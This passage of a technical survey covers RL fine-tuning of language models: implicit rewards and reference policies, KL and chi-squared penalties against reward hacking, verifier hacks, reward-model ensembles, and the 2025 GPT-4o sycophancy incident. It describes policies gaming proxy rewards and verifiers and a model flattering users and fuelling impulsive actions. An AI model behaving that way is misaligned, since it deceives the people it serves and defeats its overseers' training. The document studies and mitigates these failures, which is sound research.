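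The algorithm can cause a mismatch even if training converges. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) studied stationary policies, which further GRPO training would leave unchanged. These policies raise the probability of high-reward responses by a nonlinear rule that differs from the exponential one, so a reference trained with GRPO may not satisfy the formula for π₂. Because GRPO rescales the reward but not the penalty, the aim the reference was trained for also gets more weight than β/β₂ suggests on prompts where the scores were close together.

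### Wordings that the training data did not contain

Training a reference directly on preference pairs creates a different problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same pairs, with the same loss and language model. An explicit reward model computes the score with an output layer, and an implicit one uses the log-ratio, as DPO does.

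In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit models to prefer the responses that agreed, then tested the models on paraphrases. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. The explicit models also ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

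An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. Training can raise an implicit model's score for a response only by making that response's tokens more likely, which makes other tokens that would fit in the same place less likely. A paraphrase may use those other tokens, so its score can fall as the score of the original rises.

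Razin and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction on ordinary chat data, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Implicit models were less accurate than explicit models after GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), reports that implicit models also did worse when the test moved from summaries of Reddit posts to those of news articles. The evidence on changes of subject is therefore mixed, but both papers found that implicit models did worse when the responses changed.

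For a safety-tuned reference, this could mean that DPO made the sedative answer in the training data less likely but left a reworded version as likely as before. The penalty would then do little to discourage the reworded answer. Training an explicit harmlessness model on the same pairs and adding its score to r₁ instead would be more likely to discourage it. The experiments don't show that references trained by reinforcement learning have the same weakness. Such a reference learns from its own responses, which vary in wording, and an explicit reward model can score all of them.

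### Rare responses and unrelated models

A reward model usually gives a terrible response a moderately low score, but a log-ratio has no lower limit. If the safety-tuned reference gave the sedative answer a probability of one in a million, the implied harmlessness score would be −12.2, although r₂ is only −1. The final policy would give that answer about five times in a million. Many developers would welcome this result for sedatives, but not for a correct, unusual proof with the same low probability under the reference.

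A probability that low is also poorly determined, because training on r₂ hardly ever samples the response. The response's reward therefore has almost no direct influence on the reference, and its probability depends mostly on how the network generalises from other responses. If the reference gives a response exactly zero probability, no finite reward has the same effect.

A reference that developers did not train from π₀ contains more than its aim. Let π_s be the model from which its own training started. Then

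log(π₂/π₀) = log(π₂/π_s) + log(π_s/π₀)

Only log(π₂/π_s) comes from training on the aim. The other term is the difference between the two starting models, and it includes the unrelated traits that come with a borrowed reference.

Yang and colleagues tested a way of separating the two terms. They distilled 4-billion-parameter Qwen teachers, trained by reinforcement learning for mathematics or code, into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and gave the log-ratio a weight above 1. Measuring the ratio against the teacher's starting model gave consistently better results than measuring it against the student's. Using the teacher's starting model requires access to it and more computation, because this larger model has to score every response.

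*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the separation explicit by transferring only log(π₂/π_s) to another model. This moves the aim from the penalty to the reward, so the method is a form of aggregation whose reward nobody had to write down.

### Other measures of distance

The identity, like SACPO's equivalence, depends on the form of the penalty. Rewards add because differentiating the KL penalty produces a logarithm, as the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows.

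If the arguments of the divergence are swapped, the optimal policy divides each reference probability by the difference between a constant and the reward, so the effects of two rewards are no longer additive. When the example is repeated with this penalty at both stages, still with β = β₂ = 1, a policy trained on the summed rewards gives a sedative answer 13% of the time. Training a reference on harmlessness and then a policy on helpfulness gives 43%. Both calculations are exact, so better training would not remove the difference.

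With other penalties, some information about the reward may be impossible to recover from the trained policies. Shi and colleagues give an example with no penalty. The first of four responses scores highest on one aim and the second scores highest on the other, so each policy always gives the response that scores highest on its own aim. Either the third or the fourth response is a good compromise, but the trained policies are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those policies can determine which one it is.

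They prove that the same difficulty can arise under any penalty that lets probabilities fall to zero. They list total variation and chi-squared, two other measures of distance, among the penalties to avoid. If a penalty keeps every probability positive and meets some smoothness conditions, a developer can recover the reward from the policy. But the example with the swapped divergence shows that being able to recover the reward doesn't guarantee that training in sequence gives the right answer.

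### One coefficient with two jobs

With aggregation, β sets only how far the policy can move from the reference policy. When an objective is instead encoded in the reference policy, β also sets the weight of that objective, even if the reference policy represents it exactly.

Suppose the developer in the example halves β to 0.5 because the policy has improved too little. With aggregation and equal weights, the probability of the sedative answer falls from 13% to 7%, because the policy follows the sum of the rewards more closely. With the exact reference, the weight of harmlessness also halves, and the probability of the sedative answer rises to 35%. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model on a reward and penalises it for diverging from a teacher instead of from the starting model, so its β likewise controls how strongly the teacher's qualities count relative to the reward.

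A second penalty, towards π₀, separates the two roles. If the strengths are b₂ towards π₂ and b₀ towards π₀, the total penalty is b₀ + b₂ per unit of distance from π₀, and harmlessness has weight b₂/β₂. In the example with a total of 0.5, keeping that weight at 1 requires b₂ = 1 and b₀ = −0.5, so the second penalty would reward the policy for moving away from the starting model.

Yang and colleagues used an equivalent negative penalty when they gave the implicit reward a weight λ above 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_teacher^λ × π_ref^(1−λ). They distilled the mathematics and code teachers back into the 4-billion-parameter model from which both teachers had started:

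- With λ between 0 and 1, accuracy and response length lay between those of the starting model and the teacher, and both rose with λ.
- With λ = 1, the student roughly matched the teacher, scoring 46.5% against 46.0% in mathematics and 60.8% against 61.2% in code.
- With λ = 1.25, the student beat the teacher, scoring 48.0% in mathematics and 62.1% in code.
- With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student had begun to exploit tokens with misleadingly large log-ratios.

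These results broadly follow the formula, so the identity is useful for real networks as well as for tables of three responses. They also show that a reward read from a reference can be hacked like any other. However, all the models came from one family, and the tasks had answers a program could check.

### What the identity leaves out

Two objectives with the same optimum can still produce different models, because training rarely reaches it. Ackermann and colleagues studied periodically replacing the reference policy, as DeepSeek did for R1. If each stage reaches its optimum, k stages with penalty β, each starting from a new reference, give the same policy as a single stage with penalty β/k. In their experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than with a lower β, which the formula cannot explain.

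In practice, as Yang and colleagues explain, distillation often credits each token only with its own log-ratio and ignores its effect on later tokens. This shortcut can change the target when there is also a separate reward for the whole response. It does not change the target of pure distillation, because a student that matches the teacher at every token still has no divergence left.

The identity also assumes each response's probability can be adjusted freely, but all responses share the network's parameters. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that one student could learn from mathematics and code teachers together with little loss. When a medical teacher was paired with either one, the student's medical accuracy fell below that of a student trained on medicine alone. Each teacher still defined a valid implicit reward, but their updates interfered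 with each other.

If a developer has a reward model for harmlessness and would train the reference model on it, the two approaches have largely the same optimum, written in different notation. Aggregation still avoids the errors of an extra training stage and makes the weight easier to change. If the developer has a good model but no reward model, the approaches differ in substance, because the reference model supplies information that no available score contains.

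A developer who has both r₂ and π₂ can measure how closely the equivalence holds. For any two responses to the same prompt, the difference in log(π₂/π₀) should equal the difference in r₂ divided by β₂. The imperfect reference in the example clearly fails this test, because its gap between the alternatives and the sedative answer is 0.85, while the exact reference's is 2. The pairs tested should include responses that the reference rarely gives but r₁ scores highly, since errors on those responses change the final policy most.

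## What a KL penalty does against reward hacking

A reward model usually learns from comparisons of responses that the starting model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for similar responses. As training changes the policy, it begins to write responses unlike any that annotators compared, and the scores become less reliable. Developers commonly add a KL penalty towards the starting model to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. This only works if a policy with a small KL divergence from the starting model can't exploit large errors in the reward.

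### True reward against distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and tracked both the gold and proxy scores.

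The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. The second formula implies that the gold score falls back to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaked. Between those two points, the policy is past its best but still better than the starting model. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

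Gao and colleagues produced these curves with no KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on the divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so it acted much like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

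If the penalty acts like early stopping, setting β amounts to choosing a stopping point, and choosing well requires knowing roughly where true reward peaks. The divergence at that peak also depends on the optimisation method. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples produces a divergence of about 5.9, whereas reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for a similar change in scores. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

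### Extreme errors at little cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such changes exist whenever the proxy reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. If V has a light tail and X has a heavy one, the argument runs as follows:

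1. Choose a high threshold t. Let q be the probability that the starting model's response has a reward above t.
2. Raise that probability to c/t, keeping the relative proportions of the responses on each side of the threshold. However large t is, the average reward rises by roughly c or more.
3. The divergence from the starting model is then about (c/t) × log((c/t)/q).
4. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence does not shrink.
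5. Because V has a light tail, its average must approach the starting model's average as the divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward has risen by c, which can be as large as we like, with no true gain.

The table shows the divergence for c = 10. The heavy tail has q = 1/t³ and the light tail has q = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
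|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.9% of the time and exploits a very large error in the remaining 0.1%. The closed-form solution for the optimal policy also fails when the tail is heavy, because Z(x), the average of exp(reward/β) under the starting model, is infinite for every β.

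The argument depends on the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow true value to rise too. They are more concerned about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. A policy that has reached the target can still raise its proxy reward by making rare hacks more extreme, though this lowers the quality of its other responses.

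Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger one, Starling, produced approximately normally distributed scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35, because Llama was so unlikely to write that sequence.

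These tests make catastrophic failure look unlikely for the two models, but they measured the tail of the reward rather than of the error, and newer reward models may differ. Developers can also avoid the problem by capping the reward. A verifier that outputs 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, and Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid score has no heavy upper tail because it cannot exceed 0.

### A penalty that guarantees improvement

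*Correlated Proxies*, which counts a policy as hacking only if it does worse than the base policy, also proposes a different penalty. Its premise is that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal during ordinary behaviour. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars influence many human drivers, high average speed normally goes with short commutes. *Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The distribution of those states and actions is the base policy's *occupancy measure*.

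The proposed penalty is proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, χ², between the new policy's occupancy measure, μ, and the base policy's, μ₀. χ² is the average of (μ/μ₀ − 1)² over the base policy's behaviour. The bound follows from four steps, if we rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy:

1. The proxy equals r × the true reward + √(1 − r²) × an error. The error also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy.
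2. Switching policies changes the average of any quantity by the average of (μ/μ₀ − 1) × that quantity over the base policy's behaviour.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most √χ² for a quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. The error can therefore account for at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² of the gain in proxy reward. Any further gain must come from the true reward.

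This gives

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty strength in the original units as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

Suppose r = 0.6 and √χ² = 0.5. The error can contribute at most 0.40 to the gain in proxy reward, so a proxy gain of 0.45 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08. A proxy gain of 0.30 doesn't guarantee any true gain, but it would if r were 0.9, because the error could then contribute at most 0.22.

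Correlation limits the average squared error under the base policy, and χ² limits the squared change in probability, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can combine them. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows much more slowly. Across the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, the χ² penalty rises as the hacks become rarer and more extreme (√χ² is about 100, 316 and 1,000), while the KL penalty falls almost to zero.

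Occupancy measures matter most in long tasks, where a small change in actions can alter every later state. For example, a driver who turns the wheel slightly too far can end up in a ditch. If we treat a language model's whole response as one action, its occupancy measure is just the distribution of prompts and responses, so the only real difference is the change from KL to chi-squared.

*Correlated Proxies* reports tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. A second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, estimated the divergence. Penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true reward in all the environments, and results were generally less sensitive to the penalty's strength with chi-squared than with KL. However, a developer who sets the strength from the formula must estimate r, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

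### Distance and direction

A verifier can accept wrong answers even if its reward has no heavy tail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with a verifier assumed to accept every correct response and some incorrect ones, which the paper calls hacks.

Suppose training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate minus β times the divergence. This objective never falls, and the acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so the divergence is at most (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the starting acceptance rate. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack then changes by at most the square root of half the divergence.

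At ordinary penalty strengths, this limit is too loose to help. If the starting model passes half the time and β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the divergence can reach 12.5. The limit on the change in probability is then 2.5, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would require a β of 25.

Even a tight limit would restrict decreases in hacking as much as increases. Suppose a verifier accepts both 17 and 71 as answers to a problem, but only one is correct. The training record of responses and rewards is the same whichever answer is correct. An update that makes 71 less likely therefore reduces hacking if 71 is wrong, but makes a correct answer less likely if 71 is right. Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without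 also risking correct answers. Their result covers a KL penalty towards a reference chosen without knowing which accepted answers are correct.

The penalty can even undo gains in accuracy. Suppose the verifier gives the same reward to the correct answer and a wrong one. The reference gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, while the policy has reached 80% and 20%. Because the rewards are equal, only the penalty affects the balance between the two answers, and it moves the policy back towards 60% correct. Moya and colleagues work through a similar case with a penalty on the ratio between two accepted responses.

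They propose that developers check some accepted responses for correctness. Their method lowers the probability of the hacks that these audits find, after removing the part of the update that would slow the growth in acceptance. They tested it on a task in which a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the digits in a sequence and the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. On test prompts, GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% correctness. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised correctness to 95.2%. The experiment compared GRPO with and without audits, so it shows the value of information about correctness, not how well a KL penalty works.

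### Hacks inherited from the reference

The closed-form solution keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded responses for any β, so hacks make up the same share of accepted responses as in the reference. Suppose the reference gives correct answers 30% of the time, hacks 10% and rejected answers 60%. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives correct answers 62% of the time and hacks 21%. Hacks still make up a quarter of accepted responses, but the policy gives them about twice as often as the reference does.

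In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how far real training departs from this prediction. They used a transformer with 101,706 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. This setup was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, the hack. They varied how many problems shared the same hack. Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over the problems.

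When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of hacks to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average share of hacks was 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%, with large differences between runs. All the problems use the same network parameters, so when the verifier rejects an answer to one problem, the update also makes that answer less likely on the others. Updates from the other 63 problems therefore suppress an answer accepted on only one, but not an answer accepted on all 64. With a separate copy of the network for each problem, the share of hacks no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer.

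A stronger KL penalty removed the helpful effect as well. With a different wrong answer for each problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of hacks to its starting level but reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Some of this loss is probably just because the penalty limits how much training can raise the pass rate. At β = 0.3, if the starting model passes a problem 5% of the time, the optimal policy would pass it only about 60% of the time.

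The penalty is more useful when training amplifies hacks. With sampled GRPO and one wrong answer shared by every problem, the share of hacks rose by 66 percentage points, so returning to the reference's proportions there would be a large improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference has a better mix of accepted answers than training would reach without the penalty. Their model is tiny, they planted the hacks themselves, and the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate, so the size of these changes may not carry over to large models.

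### Penalising the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues' alternative, *gradient regularisation*, sets no limit on the distance from a reference. It maximises

E[r] − γ ‖∇E[r]‖²

where ∇E[r] is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Hacks often exploit narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in formatting produces a much higher score. True quality rarely changes so suddenly between similar responses, so a sharp peak is probably an error. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flatter regions.

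To apply the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it and compute the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the shift, approximates the gradient of the penalty. In one set-up, the method raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

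They compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models, tuning the strength of each penalty. The first three rows of the table show how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the model's response to a reference response on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano also supplied the preferences for training the reward model, so it has the same role as Gao and colleagues' gold model. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with either a rule or a small language model as the judge.

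| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

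The KL penalty helped whenever a learned model supplied the reward. It helped most with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the language-model judge, where training without a penalty almost destroyed accuracy. When a rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and reduced the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points. The gradient penalty did best in every row. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm experiment with other reward models, the gradient penalty's advantage was largest with weak ones. With the most accurate reward model, a KL penalty whose reference they periodically reset did slightly better than the gradient penalty.

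A flat reward can also be wrong. Moya and colleagues point out that if a verifier accepts every response, the gradient is zero everywhere and the gradient penalty has no effect. In their simulated choice problem, the probability of hacks rose under gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a flat but incorrect region. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

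### Where developers keep the KL penalty

According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work on verifiable rewards has generally removed the KL penalty to let the model move further from its starting point. They cite the 2025 reports on the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and a report by the Kimi team, which kept the penalty for stability, as an exception. *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* also omitted the penalty, while DeepSeek kept a weak one for R1. These cases don't show how common each choice is.

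The GSM8K results are a reason to drop the KL penalty when a reliable rule checks the answers, and to keep some protection against reward hacking when a learned model scores them. Many developers use both kinds of reward. They may also combine several reward models to reduce errors in the reward.

### When the reference also carries an aim

A developer can replace the KL penalty with early stopping or a gradient penalty if the reference is only the starting model. But if the reference is a safety-tuned model that supplies the harmlessness objective, removing the penalty also removes that objective.

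A KL penalty toward a reference model that rarely hacks can steer the policy away from hacking. If developers chose the reference because they had checked that it rarely hacks, their choice adds information about correctness, so Moya and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply. If 1% of the reference's accepted answers are hacks and the verifier rewards all accepted answers equally, then 1% of the accepted answers from the optimal policy under the penalty are also hacks.

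A small β weakens the KL penalty's protection against reward hacking when the reward favours the bad response. With β = 0.04, a reward advantage of 0.28 multiplies that response's odds by about 1,100, before any rescaling by GRPO. With DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, an advantage of 0.007 has the same effect. A penalty this weak is unlikely to preserve an aim that conflicts with the reward.

Resetting the reference causes a related problem. Ackermann and colleagues found that periodic resets improved true reward when the reference was not needed to preserve a separate objective. But when the reference is safety-tuned, each reset replaces it with a policy that has already moved towards the other reward. In the previous section's example with an exact reference, one reset followed by more training with the same β raises the probability of the sedative answer from 13% to 35%, as halving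 β did. A second reset raises it to 63%.

Switching to a chi-squared penalty would give a guarantee about the true reward, but rewards would no longer add up across stages of training, so the aim trained into the reference model would not have a predictable weight. A developer could instead keep the KL penalty to preserve that aim and add a gradient penalty to guard against errors in the remaining reward. Ackermann and colleagues mainly tested gradient regularisation as a replacement for the KL penalty, so their results do not show how well the two would work together.

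## How combining rewards prevents or causes reward hacking

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

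OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have contributed to sycophancy. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. OpenAI published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time, so this is an informed diagnosis rather than a measured effect.

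Adding a new reward can cause reward hacking even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and user feedback scores it 1.5 points above. With β = 1, training on the primary signal alone divides the odds of flattery by 2.7, while training on the sum of the two rewards multiplies them by 1.6.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. But those user tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so a bias towards agreeable answers could raise both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update.

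Adding a signal can also reduce reward hacking if the signal is another estimate of an aim that developers already measure. Five reward models trained on the same preferences should agree, so a response that only one of them scores highly may be exploiting an error in that model. But user approval and correctness are different aims, so a response can score high on one and low on the other without an error in either score.

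### Several estimates of one aim

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores in such an *ensemble*:

- **Mean optimisation** averages the scores.
- **Worst-case optimisation** takes the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted optimisation** takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores.

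The table applies these rules to invented scores.

| Response | Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hack that fools one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Hack that fools all five | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

One reward model that is badly wrong is enough to give a reward-hacking response the highest average score. Using the lowest score instead avoids this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but it can also penalise good responses that one model underrates.

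Coste and colleagues judged the results with a large "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues had. In some experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement between annotators. They chose the best of up to 12,500 samples from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. With the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, the gold score never fell as the number of samples grew, but with the mean it fell when the reward models were trained on the mislabelled data. All three rules ended with much higher gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with mislabelled ones.

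Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it under PPO but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. With a single reward model instead of an ensemble, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles outperform single reward models, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

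Averaging reward models cannot remove an error they all share. For example, if annotators tended to prefer long answers, every model trained on their choices may overrate length. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 for one model and 1.10 for the average of five. Adding more models brings it closer to 1 but never below. The variance between the models measures only the independent parts, so the uncertainty-weighted rule does not penalise the shared error either.

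WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models into a single network, so developers only have to run one model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions makes scores on unfamiliar data more reliable. But the single network gives only one score, so developers can't use it to measure disagreement between reward models. Li and colleagues also note in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that weight averaging, like ensembling, reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

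### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their rules as separate heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression:

1. Treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score the same probability.
2. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays a cost of β KL(Q || p) for changing it.
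3. The adversary's best choice multiplies each probability in p by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the closed-form solution for the optimal policy with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. The average reward under that distribution, plus the adversary's cost, is

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over p. When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches 0, it becomes the lowest score. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the effective reward is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

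The hack that fools one model has an effective reward of 5.92 with β = 100, 5.35 with β = 10 and 4.22 with β = 1. The honest answer scores 5 at every β, so the formula ranks it above the hack only when β is below about 5.4. The normal approximation with β = 1 gives the hack −2, lower than any model's score, because four scores of 4 and one of 14 are far from a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, which give too little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

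They use the same β for the adversary's cost and for the KL penalty on the policy, though they say the two need not be equal. With a shared β, the plain mean is nearly sufficient when the penalty is strong, but more caution about the reward is needed when it is weak. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues' results, in which the cautious rules had their clearest advantage over a single reward model when the KL penalty was small.

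Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian argument without an adversary leads to β log E[exp(r/β)], which increases the reward of uncertain responses, so their derivation does not prove that caution is correct. Under this formula with β = 1, the hack that fools one model would score 12.4. To justify caution, a developer has to assume that training will exploit the reward models' errors, and Gao and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that it will. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and their cautious formula cannot correct an error that all the models share.

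With k = 1/β, the formula is also the soft minimum that RVPO applies to normalised scores for different aims. The reason for caution is different there, because disagreement among five estimates of helpfulness means at least some are wrong, while helpfulness and brevity scores may disagree because the response is helpful and long.

### How an easy reward displaces a hard one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* examines rewards for different aims with a model small enough to analyse exactly. It has a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three kinds of response:

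- An empty response earns nothing.
- A quick guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability η.
- A worked solution is both correct and brief with probability η. Otherwise it is too long, and it is correct with probability ρ.

The parameter η measures how compatible the two aims are, and ρ measures how reliably the policy solves the problem when it tries. The table shows the outcomes for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

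| Response | Correct and brief | Only brief | Only correct | Neither | Average sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Worked solution | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 1.01 |

The worked solution is correct 91% of the time and the guess only 10%, but the guess has a higher average total reward. This is because the guess always earns a reward, while 9% of worked solutions earn nothing.

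Li and colleagues call a rule *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards leaves the combined score unchanged. They prove that if a symmetric rule gives credit for earning either reward alone, and η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of guessing to 1 from any starting policy. They analyse the average update and ignore sampling noise.

The decline can come late in training. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45% worked solutions, 5% guesses and 50% empty responses. Worked solutions become more common at first, because they earn more reward than empty responses. Guesses then gradually replace them, reaching 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates. If the developer's true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the final policy scores 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a policy that always gives worked solutions.

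Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. A developer who valued the two aims equally would be right to prefer the guess in this example. Li and colleagues count the result as hacking only if the worked solution has the higher true reward.

### How GRPO can erase a small weight

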